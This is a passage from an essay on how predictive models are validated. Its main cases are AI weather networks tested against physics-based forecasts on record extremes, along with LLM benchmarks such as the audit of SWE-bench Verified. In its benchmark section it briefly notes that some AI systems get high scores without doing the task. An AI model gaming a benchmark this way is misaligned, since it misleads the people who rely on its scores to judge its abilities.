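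These were small problems, with at most 3,000 training examples and networks of two hidden layers, so the exact percentages may not apply to a global weather network. But the pattern recurs elsewhere. *SteelAgent* (2026) tested 90% intervals for the strength of steel, using decision trees with a conformal correction. Coverage ranged from 37.6% to 91.0%, depending on which data the test held out. The average width of the intervals varied only between 357 and 412 megapascals, so a user could not have predicted the failure from the intervals alone. Coverage was lowest when the test steels came from a source that had contributed no training data. *SteelAgent* suggests tracking coverage as new measurements arrive, which can reveal a shortfall but not what kind of shift caused it.

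People can also ask a language model how confident it is in an answer, then compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on a standard set of multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the training that turned it into a chat assistant, but less closely afterwards. In 2025, Long Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, about 2,500 expert-level questions, and asked models for both an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. GPT-4o got about 3% of the questions right, though newer models get far more, and by their measure its confidence was typically off by more than 80 percentage points. Good calibration was especially hard on this test because Phan and colleagues had screened out questions that leading models could already answer. A model whose confidence was about right on a typical mixture of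 questions would be badly overconfident on the remaining ones, for the same reason that coverage fell from 90% to 70% in the example of the unusual days.

### Where the error comes from

A developer with an interval of ± 2.4 °C knows how often past forecasts missed by more than that, but not why they missed. The cause may be too little training data, an unlucky training run, errors in the weather record, or weather that is unpredictable at that scale. Each would call for a different remedy. She can learn something about the first two causes by retraining the network on other samples and from other starting weights. The remaining error still mixes real noise with any bias that all the retrained networks share. Jakeman and colleagues report progress in estimating the error of hybrid models, where reliable equations surround a less reliable part, but think that purely learned models still need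 a great deal of research.

This loss matters little to someone who needs only the odds in familiar conditions. A fruit grower deciding whether to protect an orchard from frost can use the 90% interval without knowing what caused past misses. For her purpose, a conformal interval is in one respect better supported than the range from V&V 20, because it has a definite probability and does not require independent or Gaussian errors. Forecasters can also put a conformal interval around a physics-based forecast, given enough past forecasts and measurements, so this advantage is not specific to networks. They would have to compare either kind of forecast with observations to learn whether it stays calibrated in extreme weather.

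The sources of error matter much more when conditions are new. A climate modeller can simulate a world four degrees warmer on a finer grid and vary the inputs and coefficients, so she can estimate three of the four errors before anyone observes such a world. She has to judge the fourth, model-form error, from present conditions and from what she knows the equations leave out, and it may well be the largest. A network's developer can measure how far retrained networks disagree about the warmer world, and the ensembles that Lawal and colleagues tested suggest that this disagreement is a useful warning. But it does not measure any bias that the networks share, and errors on calibration cases from today's climate no longer guarantee that the interval is wide enough.

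## Comparing predictions with observations

Testing whether a forecast is reliable in extreme conditions requires comparing it with observed extreme weather. Engineers count this as validation, but a close match means little until evaluators specify what the model is for. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that they should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not whether it is accurate in general. A forecast that is usually within 2 °C may be adequate for estimating a week's demand for heating, but not for deciding whether to grit a road on a night when the temperature will be close to freezing.

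Parker also thinks modellers make validation too easy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she complains that too much of it is "little more than side-by-side comparison" of output and data. She prefers what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, which a model would probably fail if the claim being tested were false. To design such tests, Parker wants an account of the common errors in simulations and how to look for each one.

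Suppose someone claims that a network forecasts record heat well, when in fact it never forecasts anything much above the old record. Its typical error is 1.5 °C on 997 ordinary days and 5 °C on three record days. The root mean square error, a common overall score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{997 \times 1.5^2 + 3 \times 5^2}{1000}} \approx 1.52\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

Without the three failures, the figure would be 1.50 °C. A network that is useless in record heat would therefore pass this test almost as easily as a good one.

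A held-out test drawn from the same distribution as the training data contains few rare events, so it reveals little about how well the model predicts them. Validation starts from the model's purpose. If a city wants heat warnings, evaluators need to test the model on heatwaves and know how much worse the city considers a missed heatwave than a false alarm.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

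In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their network GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets. HRES is the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and many meteorologists considered it the best physics-based forecast. Each target was one variable, such as temperature at a certain height, forecast a certain number of hours ahead. The result showed that a learned model could compete with the leading simulation in ordinary use. But each score was an average over the globe and a whole year, so record-breaking weather had little effect on it.

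Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts of such extremes separately. They used ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, to find the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each grid point and calendar month over 1979 to 2017. They then looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 alone they found 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, although one heatwave can account for many cases by breaking records at neighbouring grid points.

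Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and another network, FuXi, forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). A third network, Pangu-Weather, did not, but all three forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than the networks at almost every lead time. The networks forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

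Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem extrapolating. They think HRES avoids it because physical principles do not cap its forecasts at past records. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that for the most extreme events, "physics-based models remain indispensable".

This was a much more severe test of whether these networks could replace HRES for heat warnings than the 2023 comparison was. It was a less severe test of the explanation that the networks cannot extrapolate. The result would support that explanation only if a network that could extrapolate would probably have passed, and the way developers trained these networks gives reason to doubt that.

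### Why squared error mutes extremes

Suppose that today's atmosphere leaves two possibilities for Friday: a 70% chance of 38 °C and a 30% chance of 44 °C. The local record is 41 °C. A developer trains a network to minimise squared error, so for many such days the best single forecast $x$ is the one that minimises

$$0.7\,(x-38)^2 + 0.3\,(x-44)^2.$$

The minimum is at the average, $0.7 \times 38 + 0.3 \times 44 = 39.8$ °C. The network therefore never forecasts a record, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. When the temperature reaches 44 °C, the network's forecast is 4.2 °C too low. HRES instead computes one possible future, so if it had the odds right, it would forecast 44 °C about three times in ten.

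Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average can fall further short of the outcomes as evaluators select more extreme ones. With or without a cap, one might therefore expect the growing shortfall that Zhang and colleagues observed.

Selecting cases by outcome causes another problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who forecast 44 °C every day would have no error on the days that reached it, and a score computed only on those days would not count the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues made several further checks to address this. In one, they selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not it occurred. HRES again did better, though on far fewer cases.

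### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

Forecasters can avoid choosing between the average and one possible future by giving a probability for every outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades such a forecast. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the temperature will be at or below $z$, and let $y$ be the observed temperature. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz,$$

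where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the observed temperature was at or below $z$, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

For the forecast of 38 °C or 44 °C, $F$ is 0.7 everywhere between the two temperatures. If Friday reaches 44 °C, the score is $0.7^2 \times 6 = 2.94$. If it reaches only 38 °C, the score is $(0.7-1)^2 \times 6 = 0.54$. The average over many such days is $0.3 \times 2.94 + 0.7 \times 0.54 = 1.26$. For a forecast that treats one temperature as certain, the CRPS is the size of the error, so always forecasting 38 °C would average 1.8 and always forecasting 44 °C would average 4.2. The CRPS is a proper score, meaning that the correct probabilities have the best expected score.

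To focus on records, evaluators can count only the part of the integral above 41 °C. A forecaster who gives the correct probabilities then scores 1.47 when the record is broken and 0.27 when it isn't, an average of 0.63. One who always forecasts 44 °C scores 0 on record days but 3 on all other days, an average of 2.1. This version avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it still penalizes false alarms.

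In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues used this score to measure how much information about extremes a single-valued forecast carries. For each model and place, they worked out what weather had tended to follow forecasts of a given size. If 44 °C had followed a forecast of 39.8 °C three times in ten, they treated that forecast as a 30% chance of 44 °C. They assumed only that a higher forecast should never imply lower temperatures. They then scored the resulting probabilities for 702 start times in 2020.

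By this measure, GraphCast was better than HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time that Biegert and colleagues examined, including rainfall and air pressure, which Zhang and colleagues had left out. Its forecasts of records may have been too mild, but they still distinguished record-breaking days from others. However, Biegert and colleagues fitted the translation to the same year they used for scoring, so they measured the most a forecaster could get out of the model. A forecaster who reads 39.8 °C and doesn't know the network's typical errors will still not issue a warning.

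### Learned models that forecast probabilities

Developers have also built networks that produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. Zhang and colleagues expected these networks to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because they learn from the same reanalysis. According to Physics World, the team has begun testing them.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two neural networks, WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble of 50 physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting states. It grades their forecasts of record heat over land in 2022 using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). For forecasts three days ahead, the networks' scores were 24% and 21% better than the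 ensemble's.

Between 39% and 45% of the new records were hotter than any forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on the lead time. For WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. Weather services usually correct such ensembles statistically before using them, and a simple correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%. The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than either network.

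Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. Most of these studies treat a reanalysis or a similar estimate, rather than raw measurements, as the truth, but such estimates can disagree about which cases broke records. For 2022, ERA5 and the analysis from which ECMWF starts its daily forecasts contained about 623,000 and 796,000 record-breaking cases, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The networks still performed better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble at the stations. But about half of the station records were hotter than every one of the networks' forecasts, compared with 62% to 63% for the ensemble.

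Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four probabilistic networks on heat, cold and wind in the same year. When they took ERA5 as the truth, all four scored better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records. Results for wind were mixed. For heat, the networks' advantage grew as the threshold rose further above the old record.

Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 21% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat records, but about 99% of the gain came from cases in which no record occurred. When a record did occur, its full range of forecasts scored about 3% worse. For the most extreme heat, the physics-based ensemble gave probabilities about eight times too high on average, so a network could score much better by raising fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms are useful in a warning system, but they are not evidence that the network predicts unprecedented heat when it comes.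 There were also only 28 cases of the most extreme heat, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

### One set of forecasts, several rankings

Zhang later joined Biegert in a study designed to explain the contradictory results. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Biegert, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a third network, Aurora, at 708 start times in 2022. All four models began from the same estimates of the atmosphere, and the team checked them against the same estimates. For record heat, over all lead times together, the results were:

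| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES missed the fewest records and raised the most false alarms. It generally had the lowest squared error in the record-breaking cases alone, as in the original study. The team also calculated squared error over all cases, counting only the part of each error that lies above the record. HRES came last by this measure at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best.

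The second measure is also biased. Suppose the record is 41 °C. A forecast of 39 °C followed by a temperature of 43 °C gets a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 43 °C followed by a temperature of only 39 °C gets a penalty of 12. The second measure therefore penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, whereas the first doesn't penalize it at all. Neither measure suits a city that fears missed heatwaves but would lose the public's trust if most of its warnings were false. When the team separated how informative the forecasts were from how well their sizes matched the outcomes, the four models were about equally informative, though Pangu-Weather was somewhat less so. The rankings differed mainly because the measures treated overstatement and understatement differently.

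These results support Parker's point about purpose, since nobody can say which model forecasts extremes best without deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. But forecasting the average explains only the mild forecasts that Zhang and colleagues found in the networks, not the smaller errors they found in HRES. In the example of Friday's weather, a physics-based run that produced each temperature with the right probability would still forecast 38 °C on seven in ten of the days that reached 44 °C. Its mean squared error on those days would be $0.7 \times 6^2 = 25.2$, compared with $4.2^2 \approx 17.6$ for the network. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage.

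For heat, one possible explanation is that HRES forecasts too many records, which doesn't count against it when evaluators look only at records that occurred. Another is the choice of reference data. Zhang and colleagues had mainly compared the networks with ERA5 and HRES with ECMWF's own analysis, though they also ran a comparison using only ECMWF's analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid. In forecasts two days ahead, the three networks had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when ERA5 supplied both the records and the true temperatures, but HRES did best when ECMWF's analysis supplied the true temperatures.

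HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever dataset was used. In the 2022 comparison, HRES also forecast about the right number of wind records, so overstatement is less likely to explain its smaller errors that year. The wind results are therefore the better evidence that these networks have a real weakness.

### Records and extrapolation

Most of the evidence on probabilistic networks covers a single year, 2022. Wessel and colleagues also tested a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 against the physics-based ensemble for 2020. This version predicted record heat better than the ensemble when both were scored against ERA5, but worse when they were scored against ECMWF's analysis. The main results cover only temperature near the ground, which varies smoothly and provides many cases, and Wessel and colleagues say these results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Neither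 October study of these networks tested extreme rainfall or tropical cyclones.

A local record is also an imperfect test of extrapolation. A temperature that is new for London in July may be ordinary in Madrid, and the training data for a global network includes Madrid's weather. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred elsewhere. Researchers can test extrapolation more directly by removing a type of storm from the training data. Forecasting centres are also recording how learned models perform in daily use.

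The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that modellers can also compare parts of a simulation with relevant experiments. This helps when observations are this scarce, because a modeller can, for example, check a formula for evaporation in a laboratory at temperatures that no weather station has recorded. GraphCast has no separate part for evaporation, so its users depend on the few extreme cases on record.

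### Systems with no fixed purpose

Despite their disagreements, these researchers know what a weather model is for and can later check its forecasts against the actual weather. Developers of a general-purpose language model have neither advantage. They release one system, and its users then decide whether to draft contracts with it, repair software or ask about chest pain. A model may be adequate for one of these uses and dangerous for another.

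Developers mostly test general abilities, such as reasoning or programming, with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They hope that a high score will predict good performance in many uses. For that they need construct validity, which is evidence that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

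In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmarks meet this standard. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Many were meant to measure qualities whose definitions are vague or disputed, such as harmlessness. About 27% used tasks that were convenient to collect. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show that a model can handle harder numbers.

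Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. If two models score 71% and 73% on 200 questions, the random choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the second model may not be better. Many benchmark designers have not yet reported a margin of error, which is a more basic step than choosing between proper scores, as weather researchers now debate.

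Even a benchmark with a clear task can fail to measure ability reliably. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the code to solve each problem, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI had professional programmers screen the problems in 2024, and AI companies then widely used the scores to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve. In at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark), the tests rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that some of the problems had been in the training data of leading models.

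The benchmark failed Parker's standard in two ways. A model with little skill could pass some tasks by remembering the published solution, and a skilled model could fail others because the tests were wrong. Once the best models solve most of the sound problems, which model ranks first can depend on the faulty ones. Some AI systems also find ways to get a high score without doing the task.

An organisation can restore a fixed purpose by validating a model for its own use. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records could have doctors check several hundred randomly chosen summaries and count the omissions that would have changed a patient's treatment. It could add cases where omissions are especially likely, such as patients who take many medicines. The result would be evidence about summaries produced at that hospital by the version of the model the doctors checked. If staff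 then began asking the same model for diagnoses, they would need a new test.

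## Controlled experiments on trained models

Comparing forecasts with observations tests a model only on conditions that have occurred. People who build simulations also run experiments. They give the program an artificial case whose answer is known from theory, or they change one thing and check whether the result changes as physics requires. For example, if they remove the water vapour from a simulated hurricane, the storm should die, because condensing vapour supplies its energy.

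Researchers have begun to run controlled experiments on learned models to find out whether a network that predicts well has learned something like the law behind its data, or only patterns that hold in ordinary cases. Either could produce high scores. Giving a weather model a state that real weather never produces can help to distinguish the two, because the law still applies there and the patterns may not.

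### Disturbing an average atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four such experiments on Pangu-Weather, one of the networks that Zhang and colleagues later tested on record-breaking weather. They started from the average atmosphere of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. Left alone, the network would change this average at every step, and the change would hide the effect of a small disturbance. Hakim and Masanam therefore subtracted it. If $N(x)$ is the network's forecast from the state $x$, and $\bar x$ is the average state, they computed

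$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \left[N(\bar x) - \bar x\right] + F,$$

where $F$ is a steady influence such as heating. With $F = 0$ and a start at $\bar x$, the right-hand side equals $\bar x$, so nothing happens. Any change that follows a disturbance is then the network's response to it.

Each disturbance covered a limited area. Physics limits how fast the effects of a disturbance can spread in the real atmosphere, but nothing in the training stops a network from changing the weather over Brazil one step after a change over Japan. In all four experiments, the effects spread outwards from the disturbed area, although Hakim and Masanam had expected an immediate global response.

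The hardest experiment lowered a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere over the North Pacific and left the wind unchanged. Real weather hardly ever contains such a mismatch between wind and pressure. After one hour of Pangu-Weather's forecast, the air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had reached 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six it was blowing nearly along the lines of equal pressure, as winds outside the tropics usually do. The Earth's rotation should turn moving air in this direction and at roughly this rate. The model therefore reproduced both the usual wind pattern and a physically plausible way of reaching it.

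Two other experiments also matched known results. Weak, steady heating of the tropics produced the wind pattern that Taroh Matsuno and Adrian Gill had derived from simplified equations decades earlier. An isolated disturbance over the winter North Pacific grew into a train of storms with fronts, while the same experiment in summer conditions produced much weaker storms.

In the last experiment, the researchers added a weak low-pressure system to the summer Atlantic. It grew into a hurricane only if its pressure started more than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below the surroundings. When they set the humidity to zero, a low died away even though it had previously intensified rapidly. The humidity result is weaker evidence that the model learned physics than the turning wind is, because a network could learn that dry air goes with weak storms without learning anything about condensation.

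Hakim and Masanam concluded that the network encodes realistic physics for the experiments they tried. They compared the results with theory and earlier publications, and the agreement was mostly qualitative. They did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model.

### The missing butterfly effect

Pangu-Weather failed a different experiment in the same year. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow until they ruin the forecast. Theory and detailed simulations imply that very small errors in weather forecasts grow much faster than large ones, because they alter individual storm clouds within hours and then spread to larger weather systems. Each halving of the initial error therefore adds less useful forecast time than the last, whereas it would add a full day every time if errors of all sizes doubled daily. If the first halving gained a day, the second half a day,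 the third a quarter, and so on, no number of halvings could gain more than two days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect and think it limits forecasts to about two weeks.

Selz and Craig reported in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023) that Pangu-Weather completely failed to reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors. According to LMU Munich, the network would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

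In 2026, Selz and Craig repeated the experiment in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* and added Aurora, GraphCast, FourCastNet, GenCast and the hybrid NeuralGCM. They started each model from five states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. For comparison, they ran ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, on grids from 2.5 to 80 km. On the 2.5 km grid, the energy in the wind differences between runs grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mostly where it was raining.

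Pangu-Weather and Aurora again showed only slow growth. GraphCast's differences grew quickly, which seemed like an improvement. When Selz and Craig varied the initial error, they even found a predictability limit of about 15 days for GraphCast, compared with 12 to 13 for ICON. But the growth was unrelated to rain and looked like numerical noise, probably from the low precision of calculations on graphics processors. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM also showed fast growth on graphics processors, but it disappeared completely when Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors.

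The study checked six features of the butterfly effect, including where errors grow and at what scale. ICON reproduced all six at least roughly, even on coarse grids, but no learned model reproduced them consistently. The failure therefore persisted in newer networks of several designs. GraphCast might have passed if the study had measured only how fast errors grow.

Selz and Craig used a single starting date. They had to judge the networks against theory and simulations, which are imperfect, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from nearly identical states. They found no indication that the failure harms daily forecasts, where initial errors are much larger and grow in a generally realistic way in the networks too. The failure matters more to a scientist who wants to use a network to find out how far ahead weather is predictable.

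### Better forecasts from less realistic models

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the failure to the training data. States sampled once every 24 hours, on a grid too coarse for individual clouds, don't capture the small, fast motions through which tiny errors grow.

They tested this explanation on Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations in which 8 slow variables, representing large weather systems, interact with 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks with the same design and loss, varying only the training data, so that half learned to forecast the future and half to reconstruct the past.

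Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. They could also reconstruct the past, which should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out differences, so a program that runs the true equations backwards magnifies every small error until the numbers blow up. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step behaved much more like the true system, in that tiny errors grew fast and reconstructions of the past failed. But their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

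Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its developers trained separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each continuously, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0, but tiny errors grew quickly only with the shorter steps. This comparison is less controlled than the one with Lorenz 96, because the 1-hour network needs 24 passes to cover a day, which gives its own errors more chances to build up. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also do not claim that the model's behaviour is the real butterfly effect, because the fastest growth did not always occur where it was raining.

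Selz and Craig had proposed a somewhat different explanation, pointing out that reanalyses contain large errors of their own and that the usual losses favour average forecasts. But the Lorenz 96 data came straight from the equations, free of reanalysis errors, and networks trained with squared error reproduced the fast growth once they had complete data. The missing small scales therefore seem the better explanation.

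The Lorenz 96 result is strong evidence that good predictions don't show that a network has learned the underlying law, because the networks that forecast best were the least like the system they were forecasting. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that weather networks still learn some physics, namely the average effect of small motions on large ones, and avoid the rapid error growth that comes from representing the small motions explicitly. This is useful for forecasting next week's weather but may be a handicap in projecting a changed climate.

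### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied "gray swans", events that are physically possible but absent from the record, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They deliberately removed every state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa from the 1979 to 2015 training data. This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They trained FourCastNet on the rest and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

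The pressures the network forecast barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the network forecast that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023, but the network forecast a moderate Category 3 storm.

Sun and colleagues also trained networks on a record from which they had removed the same number of states at random but kept the strong storms. These networks did about as well as those trained on the full record, so the shorter record did not cause the problem. The usual evaluations would not have revealed it, because the network trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones.

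Networks did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. These networks forecast that storms in the affected region would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the network trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as one trained on the full record. Deep lows from the middle latitudes did not help, although the training data still contained many with pressures below 988 hPa. Those lows get their energy mainly from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get it from condensation. The networks could generalize from strong storms in one ocean to similar storms in another, but not from weak cyclones to strong ones.

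Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a physical law. Air that circles a storm needs an inward force to keep it turning, and the pressure difference supplies it. Above the lowest layer of air, the balance is approximately

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV,$$

where $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind speed around the storm, $g$ the strength of gravity and $f$ a number for the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 20° latitude, $f$ is about 0.00005 per second. A wind of 50 metres per second at 50 km from the centre then requires the pressure surface to rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. If the surface rose only half as steeply, it could balance a wind of only 35 metres per second.

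Storms in the reanalysis obeyed this law, but FourCastNet's forecasts did not within about 200 km of the centre. This was true even when the network had trained on the full record and forecast the storms' strength fairly well, which makes it another case of successful prediction without the law. Sun and colleagues infer that the lack of balance was not the main reason the other network failed, so forcing a network to obey the law might not help it forecast unprecedented storms.

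They tested only one design and one type of extreme because they had to train 25 networks from scratch, each for about a week on four graphics processors. They expect newer networks to fail too, because they learn in much the same way. But Van Velthoven and colleagues caution against assuming that networks that forecast probabilities fail in the same ways as networks that give a single forecast.

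Later studies have not settled the matter. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three newer networks on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational networks improved on the physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. But these were ordinary forecasts by networks that had strong cyclones in their training data.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) comes closer to a removal experiment. It describes StormGen, a network that extends six hours of observed rain into a complete storm. Its developers withheld storms from training under a rule fixed in advance, and report that the generated rainfall agreed with the withheld storms. But users choose the storm's intensity, so StormGen does not have to predict that a storm will become extreme. The paper still calls it an open question whether learned models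 can produce events more extreme than any in their training data.

Some researchers use weather models to create unprecedented storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would make it behave like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the United States in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. This result is not evidence that the model extrapolates correctly, because nobody knows what the real atmosphere would have done from that starting state. A search for extreme outcomes may also find states where the model is wrong.

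### Orbits and binding sites

The laws of the atmosphere are complicated, and a weather network might have learned some of them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose a case with one short law, Newton's law of gravity. The force between a planet of mass $m$ and a sun of mass $M$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = \frac{GmM}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate planets in many solar systems, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' positions. It did so accurately, even for solar systems it had never seen.

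They then trained the network further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed little further training. This network predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues compare the network with Johannes Kepler, who used ellipses to predict orbits accurately but could not derive the forces.

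They also devised a more general test, which they tried on the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A researcher labels every position 0 or 1 at random, adapts the network to a few of these labels and has it predict the rest. If the network has learned to represent positions, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same position. A network that always outputs 1 would also pass this check, so the researcher also checks that sequences ending in different positions often get different labels. After repeating this many times with new random labels, Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group sequences by which moves were legal next, which was all their original training had required them to predict.

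The adaptation itself might fail even if the original network contained the law. In the orbit task, the orbits also gave the network little information about the size of the force, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit around a much heavier sun hardly does. Missing information does not explain the Othello result, because the moves determine the position completely. The test also has some practical value, since networks that did better on it learned new tasks of the same kind better.

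Biochemists have run a similar experiment on programs that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested four of them, including AlphaFold 3, on an enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP. They replaced the amino acids lining the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another version, they used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should block the site. The programs still tended to put ATP in its usual place.

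Such programs must place every molecule they are given somewhere, so the glycine result alone does not show that they predicted binding. The phenylalanine result is more clearly an error, because ATP cannot occupy space that other atoms fill. It suggests that the programs relied on training examples of this enzyme or similar ones with ATP in that position.

### Cases nobody has tried

Pangu-Weather passed Hakim and Masanam's four experiments but failed Selz and Craig's, although the four passes might reasonably have led someone to expect another. A failure can refute the claim that a network has learned a law, provided the researchers know what the law implies for that case, but a pass supports the claim mainly for disturbances similar to the ones they tried.

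A simulation's equations support conclusions beyond the tested cases, because the instruction that deflects moving air at 40° north would also run in states nobody has simulated. Nobody has identified a part of the learned weather model Pangu-Weather that does this job in both tested and untested cases. Researchers look for such parts in other networks by changing the networks' internal activity.

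A defender of learned models can reply that simulations lack this advantage where they rely on tuned cloud formulas, because modellers must also find out by experiment how those formulas respond to new conditions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call these formulas the leading source of structural uncertainty in physics-based models. Equations for the large-scale flow do not guarantee a realistic response either. NeuralGCM includes such equations but failed the butterfly test, a failure that Selz and Craig attribute to how its developers trained the learned part.

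This reply is right about the tuned parts, but the rest of the simulation still limits how badly they can go wrong. None of these researchers ran the equivalent of the FourCastNet experiment on a simulation, which would mean retuning its cloud formulas using only weak cyclones and then having it forecast a Category 5 storm. The simulation might well get the storm's strength wrong, but on a fine enough grid the storm's wind and pressure should still roughly balance, because that balance follows from the equations of motion, not the tuning.

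## Agreement between models

Modellers who suspect that a forecast storm owes its strength to a doubtful cloud formula can change the formula and run the simulation again. They can also compare it with simulations from other groups, which use other formulas. If the storm strengthens in all of them, the modellers may reason as follows:

1. Each model contains assumptions that nobody can fully defend.
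2. The models differ in those assumptions.
3. They give the same result anyway.

When models that make different doubtful assumptions agree on a result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. Philosophers call this robustness reasoning. It doesn't rule out that the result depends on something all the models assume or all leave out.

### Independent lies

In 1966, the population biologist Richard Levins defended studying a problem with several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If the models agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

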